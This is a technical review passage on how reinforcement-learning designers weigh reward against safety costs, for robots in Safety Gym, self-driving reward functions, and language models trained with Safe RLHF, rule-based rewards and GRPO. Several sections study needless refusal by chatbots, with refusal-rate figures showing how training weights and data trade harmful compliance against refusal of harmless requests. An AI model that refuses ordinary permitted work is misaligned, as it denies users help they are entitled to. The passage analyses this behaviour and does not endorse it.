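Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran a harder test in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, lowering the cost limit in Safety Gym's Push tasks from the usual 25 to zero. Their method leaves safety to a planner, which looks for a route around the obstacles, while the learning agent only chooses where to go next. Each cell gives the share of episodes in which the box reached its goal, then the average cost.

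| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 0% / 8.34 | 8% / 1.39 | 77% / 5.04 | 84% / 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 3% / 4.81 | 2% / 4.73 | 40% / 27.40 | 57% / 0.00 |
| CarPush1 | 2% / 2.28 | 11% / 3.64 | 83% / 14.44 | 88% / 0.00 |
| CarPush2 | 1% / 54.02 | 0% / 7.28 | 38% / 41.58 | 58% / 0.25 |
| AntPush1 | 0% / 0.00 | 0% / 0.00 | 2% / 9.35 | 79% / 0.48 |

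From level 1 to level 2, which has more obstacles, CPO's success rate roughly halved and its cost rose three- to fivefold. The Lagrangian methods had already failed on level 1, so the extra obstacles can't be the main cause of their failure. Yang and colleagues attribute it to unstable training under the strict limit. On AntPush1, both Lagrangian methods incurred no cost but never completed the task.

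The planner's results show that every task could be completed safely, so the Lagrangian methods' low success wasn't necessary for safety. However, the planner has an advantage because it is given the obstacles' measured positions and assumes that they don't move. In a similar test with a real robot arm, the planner succeeded in eight of ten attempts and TRPO-Lagrangian in none, both with zero safety cost.

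Small differences in the table mean little. PPO-Lagrangian's cost on CarPush2 was 54.02 in the first test but 4.16 in a second, where a new goal appeared each time the box arrived. The robot almost never delivered the box in the first test, so the new goals should have had little effect on the cost.

Mani and colleagues varied the priority of safety in two tasks, turning a pen with a simulated 24-joint hand without dropping it and making the Ant robot run without falling. They raised the multiplier's starting value for a Lagrangian method and tightened the cost limit for CPO. With these changes, every agent had fewer failures during training but performed worse at the end. Both tasks are difficult to learn, so this result counts against assuming that difficult tasks need a heavier weight on safety. The designer still has to decide how much performance the avoided failures are worth.

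Giving the agent more information can improve both reward and safety, which moving along a fixed frontier between them cannot do. One method trains a network to predict how many steps away the next unsafe state is, and adds the prediction to the agent's input. With CPO on the pen task, this raised the average return from 4,154 to 7,176 and reduced failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797.

### Weights tuned separately for each environment

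Designers who tune the safety weight for each environment may end up with small weights in easy environments and large weights in hard ones. Good results wouldn't confirm this rule, because the weight and the environment changed together. A larger weight might have worked just as well in the easy environments, or a smaller one in the hard environments.

Tuning also makes results look better than they are. If eight settings are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will be, on average, about 1.4 standard deviations above their true level. A designer who repeats the search in every environment inflates the result each time, and may mistake random differences between the winning settings for a pattern.

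Papadopoulos and Vouros tuned one coefficient of their method for each task, choosing values from 0.0005 on CarButton1 to 0.01 on PointGoal1. The coefficient regularises a network that estimates whether a situation resembles the human demonstrations. It isn't a safety weight, but they tuned it towards the same trade-off between reward and cost that they report. They also tuned the rival methods for each task, which makes the comparison fairer, but their main results can't show how well one setting would work on a new task.

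Wagner and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping one safety bias for every task, which they chose after a light search.

To test the easy/hard rule, researchers could train agents with a small and a large safety weight in both environments, using the same cost limit and several seeds. If the rule holds, the small weight will do better in the easy environment and the large one in the hard environment. They should then apply the rule, without changing it or its definition of "hard", to environments they haven't used for tuning.

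### When one agent meets both

A deployed robot may move between the hall and the workshop on the same day. Suppose each place has one avoidable hazard, and driving through either one incurs a safety cost of 10. Avoiding the hazard loses 1 unit of return in the hall and 4 in the workshop. A designer who follows the rule might set λ to 0.05 in the hall and 0.5 in the workshop. The robot then drives through the hazard in the hall and avoids the one in the workshop, for a total safety cost of 10 and a loss of 4 units of return. With a single λ between 0.1 and 0.4, it would do the reverse, for the same safety cost and a loss of only 1 unit.

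If one limit covers the average cost across both places, the designer should use the same weight in both. Different weights make sense if each place has its own limit, or if a collision in the workshop does more harm, for example because people work there. In the second case, though, it would be clearer to count the collision as a higher cost.

After training, raising λ has no effect on an ordinary policy, because the weight was only part of the training objective. The designer could store a separate policy for each kind of environment, but the robot would then have to recognise where it is. Suppose that in the workshop the cautious policy has a cost of 10 and the reward-seeking policy has a cost of 100. If the robot mistakes the workshop for the hall one time in ten, its average cost in the workshop is 19, almost twice the intended 10.

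Unfamiliar environments are harder still. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method for environments that change over time. The method tightens a safety margin at a rate chosen on validation data and can fall back on the lowest-risk action. It calibrates its safety settings on training runs, so they may not suit changes unlike those seen in training. Mani and colleagues tested a milder change by training their safety network on a Button task and reusing it, unaltered, on a Goal task. The agent learned the Goal task faster than with plain CPO, but a network trained on that task gave better final performance because hazards are distributed differently in the two tasks.

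A designer can also let λ vary without labelling environments as easy or hard. A schedule raises λ as training goes on, which gives an unskilled agent time to learn to move. But it follows the same timetable in an empty hall and a crowded workshop. A weight based on measured risk can tell the two apart. For example, *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026), on training a medical language model, multiplies the weight of each objective by

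exp(α × max(0, T − s))

where T is the target score, s is the current average score and α sets the sensitivity. With α = 2 and a target of 0.9, a score of 0.5 multiplies the weight by 2.2, and a score of 0.8 by 1.2. Once the score reaches the target, the factor is 1. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, it doesn't keep growing if the shortfall persists.

A high measured cost may mean either that hazards are dense or that the agent has not yet learned to avoid them. The safety weight rises in both cases, and an unskilled agent may respond by standing still. Starting with a low weight, as RCPO did on the robot tasks, makes this less likely but allows more violations early on.

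Measuring risk separately in every state doesn't guarantee more safety. Zhao and colleagues compared TRPO-Lagrangian with a version that learns a multiplier for each state. The per-state version earned reward more consistently across robots but had higher safety costs, especially on Swimmer and Ant.

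## Weighting helpfulness against harmlessness in language models

Chatbot developers also have to weigh reward against safety. After training a language model to write fluent answers, they often continue with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model answers many prompts, other models trained on people's comparisons of answers score its answers, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. If one scoring model gives a helpfulness score R and another gives a harm score C, the training objective can be R − λC, as for a robot. An episode is usually a single answer.

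A model that balances helpfulness and harmlessness badly can give a dangerous answer (harmful compliance), such as working malware, or turn down a harmless request (needless refusal), such as a question about how to stop, or "kill," a Python process.

Suppose answering either request has a helpfulness score of 5 and refusing has a score of 0. The harm score is 4 for the malware, −2 for any refusal, and 1 for the Python answer, where the word "kill" wrongly raises the score. Refusing scores higher than answering when λ is above 0.83 for the malware request and above 1.67 for the Python question, so only a weight between those values gets both right. If the harm model gave the Python answer a score of −2, answering would score higher at any λ. Needless refusals can therefore come from errors in the harm model as well as from a large λ.

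### Safe RLHF and its seven fixed weights

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought the Lagrange multiplier into this kind of training in *Safe RLHF*. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking for 14 kinds of harm. Separating the two questions made the workers agree with each other more often, 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

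The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. It converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one, which is 73 per cent for a lead of 1 point and 95 per cent for a lead of 3 points. Only differences matter, so a score of zero has no meaning by itself. The cost model learns from the harm rankings in the same way, but an extra term in its loss pushes the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below. Zero then marks the border between safe and unsafe, which makes it a natural cost limit.

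Ideally every answer would have a cost below zero, but Dai and colleagues limit only the average cost, so the negative costs of very safe answers can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. They set the limit at 0 in the first of three training rounds and lowered it to −3 for the other two.

The multiplier follows the basic rule from earlier sections, except that the program updates its logarithm:

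ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − limit)

Here α is the dual step size. The weight λ can never reach zero, and the same violation raises a large λ by a greater percentage than a small one. With α = 0.01 and an excess of 5, λ rises from 1 to 1.05 or from 4 to 4.89.

Over the three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent, and ratings of helpfulness rose. These improvements can't be credited to the adaptive weight alone, because each round also used new comparison data and newly trained scoring models, and the later rounds added prompts that the researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The researchers also changed the multiplier's settings by hand, starting λ at 1, 0.5 and 1 in the three rounds and raising α from 0.01 to 0.04 after the first.

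Their test of fixed weights is more informative about λ itself. Training with a weight of 0.01 or 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and training with a weight of 5, 10 or 100 did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than the adaptive weight did.

The evidence for this ranking is a plot of win rates against Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates don't measure how often each model complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The sweep also included no fixed weights between 2 and 5, and a better one might lie in that range.

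Another difference, in how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point, may have affected the results at the heaviest weights. RLHF uses a penalty for this. Safe RLHF splits the penalty between reward and cost and divides the whole objective by 1 + λ, so the penalty's strength doesn't depend on λ. The formula for the fixed-weight runs, R − νC (where ν is the fixed weight), has no such adjustment. If the code followed it, a weight of 100 also made the penalty very weak relative to the harm score.

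### Fitted and hand-set weights at OpenAI

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, fitted the weights to examples before training. A language model estimates the probability that simple statements, such as "contains judgmental language" or "complies with the request", are true of each answer. The total reward is the usual helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities.

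To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. The fitting procedure searches for weights that put the better answer in every pair at least 1 point ahead in total reward. This accounts for the scale of the helpfulness score, because the safety terms must be large enough to reverse a wrong ranking by that score. The procedure runs in a few minutes on a laptop.

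They compared these weights with a scale set by hand. An ideal answer earned 1 point, one with minor style faults earned 1/3, an undesired or illogical answer lost 1/3, and one with disallowed content lost 1. In another run they multiplied all these values by 10. The table gives results for medium-sized models.

| Training signal for safety | Answers with disallowed content | Harmless requests refused |
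|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 15.1% | 4.4% |
| Fitted weights | 5.5% | 6.3% |
| Hand-set weights | 3.8% | 9.7% |
| Hand-set weights × 10 | 1.4% | 12.3% |
| Human safety comparisons | 0.7% | 24.7% |

(The headings of these two measures seem to be swapped in the paper's table of raw results. The order here agrees with its discussion.)

Both hand-set versions refused more harmless requests than the fitted one but produced less disallowed content. Most standard errors are between 1 and 2 points, so the smaller hand-set scale may not be safer than the fitted weights, though the larger scale clearly is. A developer who considers harmful compliance much worse than needless refusal might reasonably prefer the larger scale. With the smaller scale, only 2.9 per cent of answers to requests that should be refused had the ideal style, compared with 76.7 per cent with the fitted weights.

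The mix of training data can also shift the balance. The researchers' first model trained on human safety comparisons refused every harmless request in their test, although safety data made up just 1 per cent of all the comparisons. Only a third of the harmless prompts in the safety comparisons came with a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. In a separate test, changing the ratio of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer reduced either harmful compliance or needless refusal but increased the other.

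### How group normalisation changes the weight

Many developers now use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) instead of PPO. It needs no critic. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The program can combine the helpfulness and harm scores and then normalise the result, or normalise each score separately and then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that the order matters. In the following example, λ is 1 and the harm score is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

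| Answer | Helpfulness | Harm | Advantage, summed first | Advantage, normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1.21 | −0.34 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −0.73 | −1.45 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1.21 | 0.34 |

Summing first gives the largest advantage to answer 4, which is harmful. Normalising first gives it to answer 3, which is harmless. The standard deviation is 2.24 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harm. Summing first has the same effect as combining the normalised scores with a relative weight of

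λ × (spread of harm) / (spread of helpfulness)

which is 0.22 here. If the helpfulness scores for another prompt were 4.7, 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, with the same pattern of harm, their spread would be a tenth as large and the relative weight would be 2.24. The effective safety weight therefore varies from prompt to prompt, although λ is still 1.

This variation isn't necessarily a mistake. Within each group, summing before normalising keeps the original exchange rate, at which one harmful answer offsets 1 point of helpfulness. Normalising first changes that rate to 4.47 points for the first prompt and 0.45 for the other. Girgis and colleagues normalise first, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original Lagrangian exactly.

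Groups in which all the answers are equally helpful provide a stronger argument for normalising first. Suppose half the answers in such a group are harmful. If the program sums first, dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, so the harmful answers get an advantage of −1 and the others get 1, whether λ is 0.001 or 100. Changing the Lagrange multiplier λ therefore has no effect on the group. If the program normalises first, the advantages are −λ and λ, so the multiplier works as intended.

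*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) documents this cancellation with a bonus unrelated to safety. The agents earned a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. When every attempt in a group failed at the task, the bonus could account for most of the difference between their scores, and normalisation made it dominate the update. Changing the bonus's scale over a tenfold range had no consistent effect, and training collapsed every time.

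Normalising harm scores before applying λ increases the penalty on each harmful answer as the model becomes safer, even if λ is constant. If 8 of 16 answers are harmful, each harmful one has a normalised harm score of 1. If only one is harmful, its score is 3.9. This may help to remove the last violations, but it also magnifies false alarms from the harm model.

### Constrained GRPO and related methods

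Girgis and colleagues combine separate normalisation with a Lagrange multiplier for each rule. The cost is 1 if an attempt breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so a limit of 0.01 means that at most 1 per cent of attempts may break it. This is much easier to interpret than Safe RLHF's limit of −3.

They first tested the order of operations in a grid world with lava and a battery that runs down. When they summed first, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there, although the multipliers were small. When they normalised first, the agent used the 1 per cent violation rate it was allowed, and results varied less across five seeds. The agent earned reward only at the goal, so early groups probably contained many attempts that differed only in cost. In such groups λ cancels when the sum is normalised, which may explain why the agent was too cautious when they summed first.

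They also trained a model that reads images and text to plan routes for a car. The score in the table combines safety, progress and comfort, and is zero for any scene where the car breaks a basic safety or traffic rule.

| Training method | Real scenes | Synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, summed first | 0.445 | 0.347 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalised first | 0.490 | 0.370 |
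| Tuned fixed weights, summed first | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| Tuned fixed weights, normalised first | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Adaptive weights, summed first | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Adaptive weights, normalised first | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.737 | 0.536 |

Every fixed weighting made the model worse than before. Normalising first helped in each pairing, but adaptive weights made a larger difference. PPO-Lagrangian, which has a critic and doesn't use group normalisation, did about as well as the new method. The new method kept the car on the drivable area in 92.8 per cent of real scenes, short of its 99 per cent target.

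On school mathematics problems, models were rewarded for short answers, with correctness as a constraint. With a 7-billion-parameter model, normalising first gave 88.7 per cent correct answers, and summing first gave 73.1 per cent. Normalising first also gave answers about twice as long, so the two versions balanced correctness and length differently. None of these experiments measured harmful compliance or needless refusal in a chatbot, so they only indirectly support using the method to weight helpfulness against harmlessness.

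Other papers reach similar conclusions about the order of operations. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on describing images, proves that summing rewards first discards information, because answers with the same total become indistinguishable. In *Two is better than one* (2026), summing two rewards on different scales first gave one of them about ten times as much influence on the gradient as the other, and accuracy fell.

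Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalised each reward separately, but found that changing the weights still didn't reliably change the model's behaviour. They rewarded a model for answering mathematics problems correctly and for staying under a length limit. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on a competition test by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. The model learned to stay short at almost any weight because this was so much easier than being correct. Refusing is also easier than giving a useful answer that avoids harm, so changing a safety weight could have similarly little effect.

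*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that separate normalisation still weights the objectives implicitly and lets conflicting gradients interfere with each other. Researchers have nevertheless begun to combine separate normalisation with a multiplier. *SafeDojo* (2026) does this in a learned simulation to train robots that follow spoken or written instructions.

*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) uses constrained GRPO to train medical agents that must recognise when a patient needs more urgent care. The researchers capped the safety multiplier at 6 because it would otherwise have grown large enough to destabilise training. They note that the cap does not guarantee that the agents will meet the safety limit, and they report the resulting safety levels directly.

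### A small penalty for a therapy chatbot

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a chatbot in cognitive behavioural therapy with simulated patients. Another language model judged each conversation on nine skills and four possible safety violations: giving medical advice, and failing to address a crisis, abuse or the patient's difficulty in functioning. The reward was the sum of the skill scores, each scaled to between 0 and 1, minus a fixed weight λ for each violation.

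The researchers tried penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The two largest destabilised training, so they chose 0.1. The table shows the average skill score and the average rate of the four violations, both scored by the same model that supplied the training rewards.

| Chatbot | Skill | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Trained with λ = 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

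Without a penalty, the chatbot became far more skilled but slightly less safe. The penalty improved both skill and safety. One likely reason is that three of the four violations are failures to act, so a chatbot can't avoid them by refusing to talk. Noticing a crisis is also part of being a good therapist. For the chatbot trained with the penalty, clinicians found a violation rate of 0.20, higher than the judge's 0.13 but well below the 0.38 they found before training.

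Huang and colleagues attribute the instability to larger penalties, which often made the total reward negative early in training. A negative total shouldn't matter in itself, because GRPO subtracts the group mean. The judge's errors may have mattered more. About half of the violations it reported were false alarms when compared with expert labels, and a larger λ gives such errors more influence over each group of only four conversations.

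The researchers describe the untrained chatbot's average reward as negative, but by the published formula it would be about 1.1 at λ = 0.2. If the code averaged the nine skills instead of adding them, the reward would be negative, but the penalty would also be nine times as heavy relative to skill. The researchers give no separate scores for λ = 0.2 and λ = 1.0, so the sweep doesn't show how safe or skilled those models became.

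### Multiplying instead of adding

Orme, Yu and Tan (2026), in *SafeCtrl-RL*, multiply the two scores. They leave the language model unchanged and train a small agent to choose how to revise the model's instructions when an answer is unsafe or poor. With quality q and safety s both between 0 and 1, the agent's reward is

q⁶ × s⁴

A sum can give a dangerous answer a good score if its quality is high enough, but this product is zero whenever either score is zero. Changing the units of the scores also leaves the order of the rewards unchanged. For example, doubling every quality score multiplies every reward by 64.

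The exponents still act as weights. A 1 per cent drop in quality lowers the reward by about 6 per cent, and a 1 per cent drop in safety lowers it by about 4 per cent. An answer with a quality of 0.9 and a safety of 0.6 therefore gets a reward of 0.07, more than twice as much as one with the scores reversed. Safety gets its priority from an additional rule, which sets the reward to zero if any critical safety score falls below a threshold such as 0.8.

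Orme and colleagues chose the exponents by trying 25 combinations, but they measured performance by the reward itself, which depends on the exponents. An answer that scores 0.9 on both measures gets a reward of 0.90 if the exponents add up to 1 and 0.35 if they add up to 10. Unless they scored the answers from every combination with the same exponents, the comparison can't show which combination produces the best answers.

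A strict threshold can also leave the agent with nothing to learn from. In GRPO, if every attempt in a group breaks a rule, all the rewards are zero and so are all the advantages. Girgis and colleagues tried such a reward on their driving task, and the score on real scenes fell from 0.651 before training to 0.612 after.

Applying the condition to only one of the rewards avoids part of this problem. Liu and colleagues gave their model the reward for short answers only when the answer was also correct, while correct answers of any length still earned the other reward. Accuracy on the competition test rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, and the share of over-long answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. With this condition, changing the weight on length had a steadier effect. A chatbot developer could similarly reward helpfulness only when an answer is harmless. Keeping a separate reward for harmlessness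 would let the model still learn from groups in which no answer is both helpful and harmless.

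## What a hand-tuned weight conceals and how to report the trade-off

Every safety weight implies an exchange rate between reward and harm. Suppose a delivery robot receives a reward of 1 for each delivery and a penalty of 20 for each collision. It will then accept a collision in return for more than 20 extra deliveries. If a shortcut through a busy corridor allows three more deliveries a day and causes one collision every ten days, the robot gains 30 deliveries per collision and takes the shortcut. If the shortcut causes a collision every five days, the robot gains only 15 deliveries per collision and avoids the corridor.

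As with any fixed weight, doubling the reward for a delivery halves the number of deliveries that offset one collision, here from 20 to 10. At the original reward, with a discount factor of 0.99 per delivery, a collision 100 deliveries from now counts for only 20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 7.3 deliveries made today.

### Collision rates that published rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, worked out such rates for self-driving cars. They reviewed 19 papers and reconstructed the reward functions of ten, mostly by writing to the researchers. They then used each function to score a trip that ends in a crash halfway, a trip that reaches its destination, and a trip in which the car stays parked. One of the ten tasks has no collisions, and seven of the other nine reward functions score the crash higher than staying parked.

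One of the seven belongs to the CIRL method. Ten times a second, the car earns a reward equal to its speed in kilometres per hour, and it loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle. At 60 km/h, it earns back those 100 points in a sixth of a second. The crash also ends the trip, but by then the car has collected about 18,000 points, while a parked car gets none.

For the remaining two functions, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked score the same. One function trains a car to cross an intersection. It gives 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every fifth of a second. A crash halfway scores −10.1, waiting out the 20-second limit scores −1, and a successful trip scores 0.8. If p is the share of trips that succeed, the break-even point is

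0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835, or about five successes per crash. A trip is about 20 metres long, so the function prefers driving to waiting as long as the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision. The other function has a much larger penalty, and its break-even point is 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints a crash score of −515.71 for it, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed, but the final figure includes that part.)

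Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that even a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American drives about 2,000 times as far between collisions as the stricter function requires.

The break-even figure is the worst driving that the reward function scores above not driving at all. Trained cars may crash less often than that, because training still rewards fewer crashes past the break-even point. The figure also depends on the penalty for waiting. Without that penalty, the intersection car would break even at 0.26 km per collision instead of 0.11. Knox and colleagues also had to assume some speeds and route lengths, and one of the nine tasks is a racing video game. But none of these caveats comes close to explaining a factor of 2,000.

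The penalty in the intersection task would have to rise from 10 to about 180,000 to require at least 2,000 km of driving per collision. An inexperienced agent that expects such a large loss may never learn to move, which is one reason designers use mild penalties. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can define the task with the true penalty, start training with a smaller one, and raise it to the true value as the driving improves.

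They also suggest expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a delivery is worth $5, a penalty of 20 deliveries values a collision at $100. If one collision in 100,000 kills someone, the expected deaths come to $116 per collision, so a weight of 20 is too low even without counting injuries and damage. People may object to pricing deaths this way, but a weight of 20 already implies a price, and converting it to dollars makes that price visible.

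### The search behind the number

Eight research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. A reader who sees only the final weight doesn't know how many others the team discarded, or why.

The final weight may suit only the conditions of the search. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer after the search than during it, so even the length of training may differ. If researchers compare several algorithms using the final reward, the comparison favours the one they used to tune the weight. Choosing the weight on the same tasks used for the published results inflates those results further, as in the earlier example of picking the best of eight equally good settings.

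Knox and colleagues do accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune temporary rewards that they have declared separately as training aids, and they may correct the reward when the agent's behaviour shows that they misunderstood the goal.

Even a carefully chosen setting gives only one point on the frontier. Spoor and colleagues trained agents at two cost limits per task. With the basic adaptive rule, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return from 22.83 to 6.62 on PointGoal1 but left it at about 42 on PointCircle1. A paper that reported results only for a limit of 25 would hide this difference.

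The choice of limit can also decide which method looks safe. On PointButton1 with a limit of 10, only the basic rule, of the three methods, had an average cost within the limit. With a limit of 25, the other two methods met the limit and the basic rule exceeded it.

### Averages that hide bad episodes

When a limit applies to average cost, harmless episodes can offset dangerous ones. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) published percentiles as well as averages. Their method, mentioned earlier, gives every episode its own cost budget. The table shows their results on a modified version of Safety Gym's Car Goal task, with an unsafe region near the goal. The 90th percentile is the cost that one episode in ten meets or exceeds.

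| Method | Return | Mean cost | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, reward only | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 2.91 | 16.65 | 51 | 64 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| PID | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Limit on the worst episodes' average | 2.72 | 1.02 | 0 | 39 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 16.65, but one episode in ten had a cost of 51 or more. PID had a lower mean cost but a higher 99th percentile. The robot starts each episode in a random place, and the direct route probably crosses the unsafe region from only some of these places. On a task with two linked pendulums, Sootla and colleagues found that limits on average cost let the agent favour reward from some starting positions and safety from others.

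The comparison disadvantages the Lagrangian methods more than it appears to. Sootla and colleagues set the limit at the average cost of the agent trained on reward alone. That agent already roughly meets the limit, so the multiplier has little to correct, and TRPO-Lagrangian's bad episodes unsurprisingly resemble the reward-only agent's. A tighter limit would probably have reduced them. Sootla and colleagues also tuned their own method on this task but ran TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO with default settings, although they did tune TRPO-Lagrangian on two other tasks. Readers can account for this difference in tuning only because the paper discloses it.

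Percentiles can hide bad episodes too. Sauté's 99th-percentile cost is 0 and its mean cost is 0.22, so at most about one episode in a hundred produced all of the cost. Those episodes must have had an average cost of about 22 or more, which is above the limit.

### Requirements and preferences

In some cases no fixed weight leads to the right policy, but Ramirez and colleagues also object to fixed weights for reasons of accountability. A company may require that its robot have no more than one collision per 1,000 deliveries. If the designer replaces this limit with a penalty of 20 per collision, more collisions become acceptable as long as they come with enough extra deliveries. Someone then has to check after training whether the robot meets the requirement, and Ramirez and colleagues expect it to be easier for people to relax or obscure the requirement for modest gains in performance.

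An auditor can test whether a robot meets a stated limit on collisions, but not whether it complies with "a weight of 20", because the weight doesn't set a maximum collision rate. If the limit is one collision in 1,000 deliveries and the robot makes 3,000 without a collision, the auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that its rate is below the limit.

This argument supports publishing a limit more than it supports any particular way of training. A designer can tune a fixed weight by hand, publish a limit and submit the robot to the same test. An adaptive multiplier doesn't guarantee that the robot will pass. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments on PointGoal1, PID finished with an average cost of 30.84, above the limit of 25.

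Ramirez and colleagues restrict their claim to requirements that aren't negotiable. If a company would merely like its robot to move more smoothly, there may be no speed or jolt at which the motion becomes unacceptable. Any limit would then be arbitrary, and a fixed weight suits the preference better. They also concede that fixed penalties are easy to use and often work adequately, that constrained training can be harder to get right, and that a model that meets a limit in training may break it in use. But they argue that convenience doesn't justify treating a real requirement as something to trade away.

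But a limit can be as arbitrary as a weight. Sootla and colleagues based their limit on the behaviour of an agent that ignores safety, and the usual limit of 25 in Safety-Gymnasium has no obvious connection to real harm. Wagner and colleagues argue that where any violation is a catastrophe, no positive limit makes sense, and that choosing one confuses defining the problem with tuning the algorithm.

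With a target of zero, Wagner and colleagues' method still had violations in 32 per cent of episodes on the harder Point Goal task, so an operator can learn little from the target about what to expect. Societies also accept some risk, for example by letting 16-year-olds drive. A limit based on human drivers' collision rate would at least come from outside the experiment.

The limit may also be placed on the wrong quantity. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how far the cars travel per disengagement, which is when the automatic system shuts off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues note that this measure doesn't account for how difficult the roads were or how serious an accident the driver prevented. A cautious driver who takes over early worsens the car's score but may prevent collisions. A strict limit on disengagements could therefore encourage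 drivers to wait too long.

Fixed weights also can't account for a harm that the reward leaves out. If the reward has no term for passengers' comfort, the car isn't penalized for harsh braking, whatever the weight on collisions. A reward can also count one harm twice. If it has separate penalties for collisions and repair costs, both include the damage to the car, so the total penalty for a collision is higher than the collision weight suggests.

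### Single scores for reward and safety

Some researchers combine return and cost into one number to make methods easier to rank. Wagner and colleagues use "safe reward", the average return over all episodes, with the return of any episode that has a violation counted as zero. The table gives their results on Point Goal at level 2. FOCOPS and CUP are two other constrained methods in their comparison.

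| Method | Return | Cost | Safe reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 68% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 34% |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.95 | 15% |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 86% |

Safe reward shows that CUP, which has the highest return, earns little of it in safe episodes. But FOCOPS has a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO, even though it has a violation in two episodes out of three, because it earns so much in the remaining third. Wagner and colleagues therefore report the share of safe episodes alongside safe reward, and they don't count a method's safe reward as the best if fewer than half its episodes are safe.

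Safe reward is also misleading when returns are negative. An episode with a violation counts as 0 instead of as a loss, so a violation can improve the score. This is why CPO's safe reward is higher than its return. The measure also has its own exchange rate between reward and safety, because one violation cancels the whole return of the episode. For the delivery robot, a collision would cancel 30 deliveries on a busy day and 5 on a quiet one. A brief touch and a long series of crashes would count the same.

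Papadopoulos and Vouros instead divide the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage of return lost, both relative to an agent trained on reward alone. On PointGoal1, their method cut cost by 30.4 per cent and lost 80.8 per cent of the return, for a ratio of 0.38.

This ratio can favour methods that hardly improve safety. On CarPush2, the paper's method removed 76.7 per cent of the cost and scored 0.54. A competing method removed only 27.1 per cent but scored 1.16, because it lost much less return. The person who steered the robot by keyboard beat the reward-only agent on both return and cost, but the formula gives that person a score of about −0.25, which would be the worst on the task.

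Percentages of return also depend on where zero is set. Adding 10 to every return on CarPush2 would raise their method's ratio from 0.54 to about 4.2 without changing any agent's behaviour. The ranking within a task would stay the same, but ratios from different tasks aren't comparable.

A second version of the ratio penalises unstable results by adding one standard deviation to each method's cost and subtracting one from its return. On CarButton1, Papadopoulos and Vouros's method lost to one that imitates the human driver on the plain ratio, 0.64 to 0.68, but beat it on the adjusted ratio, 0.39 to 0.34. The standard deviations are taken across three training runs, so even the adjusted ratio doesn't measure the worst episodes within a run.

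Either score can be useful in a table that also reports return, cost and the share of safe episodes, but on its own, each can rank an unsafe or nearly useless policy first.

### What to report

A short report could contain everything a reader needs to judge the trade-off. The entries below are invented for the delivery robot, and each episode lasts one month.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frontier | 2,600, 2,900 and 3,000 deliveries a month at limits of 1, 2 and 4 collisions |
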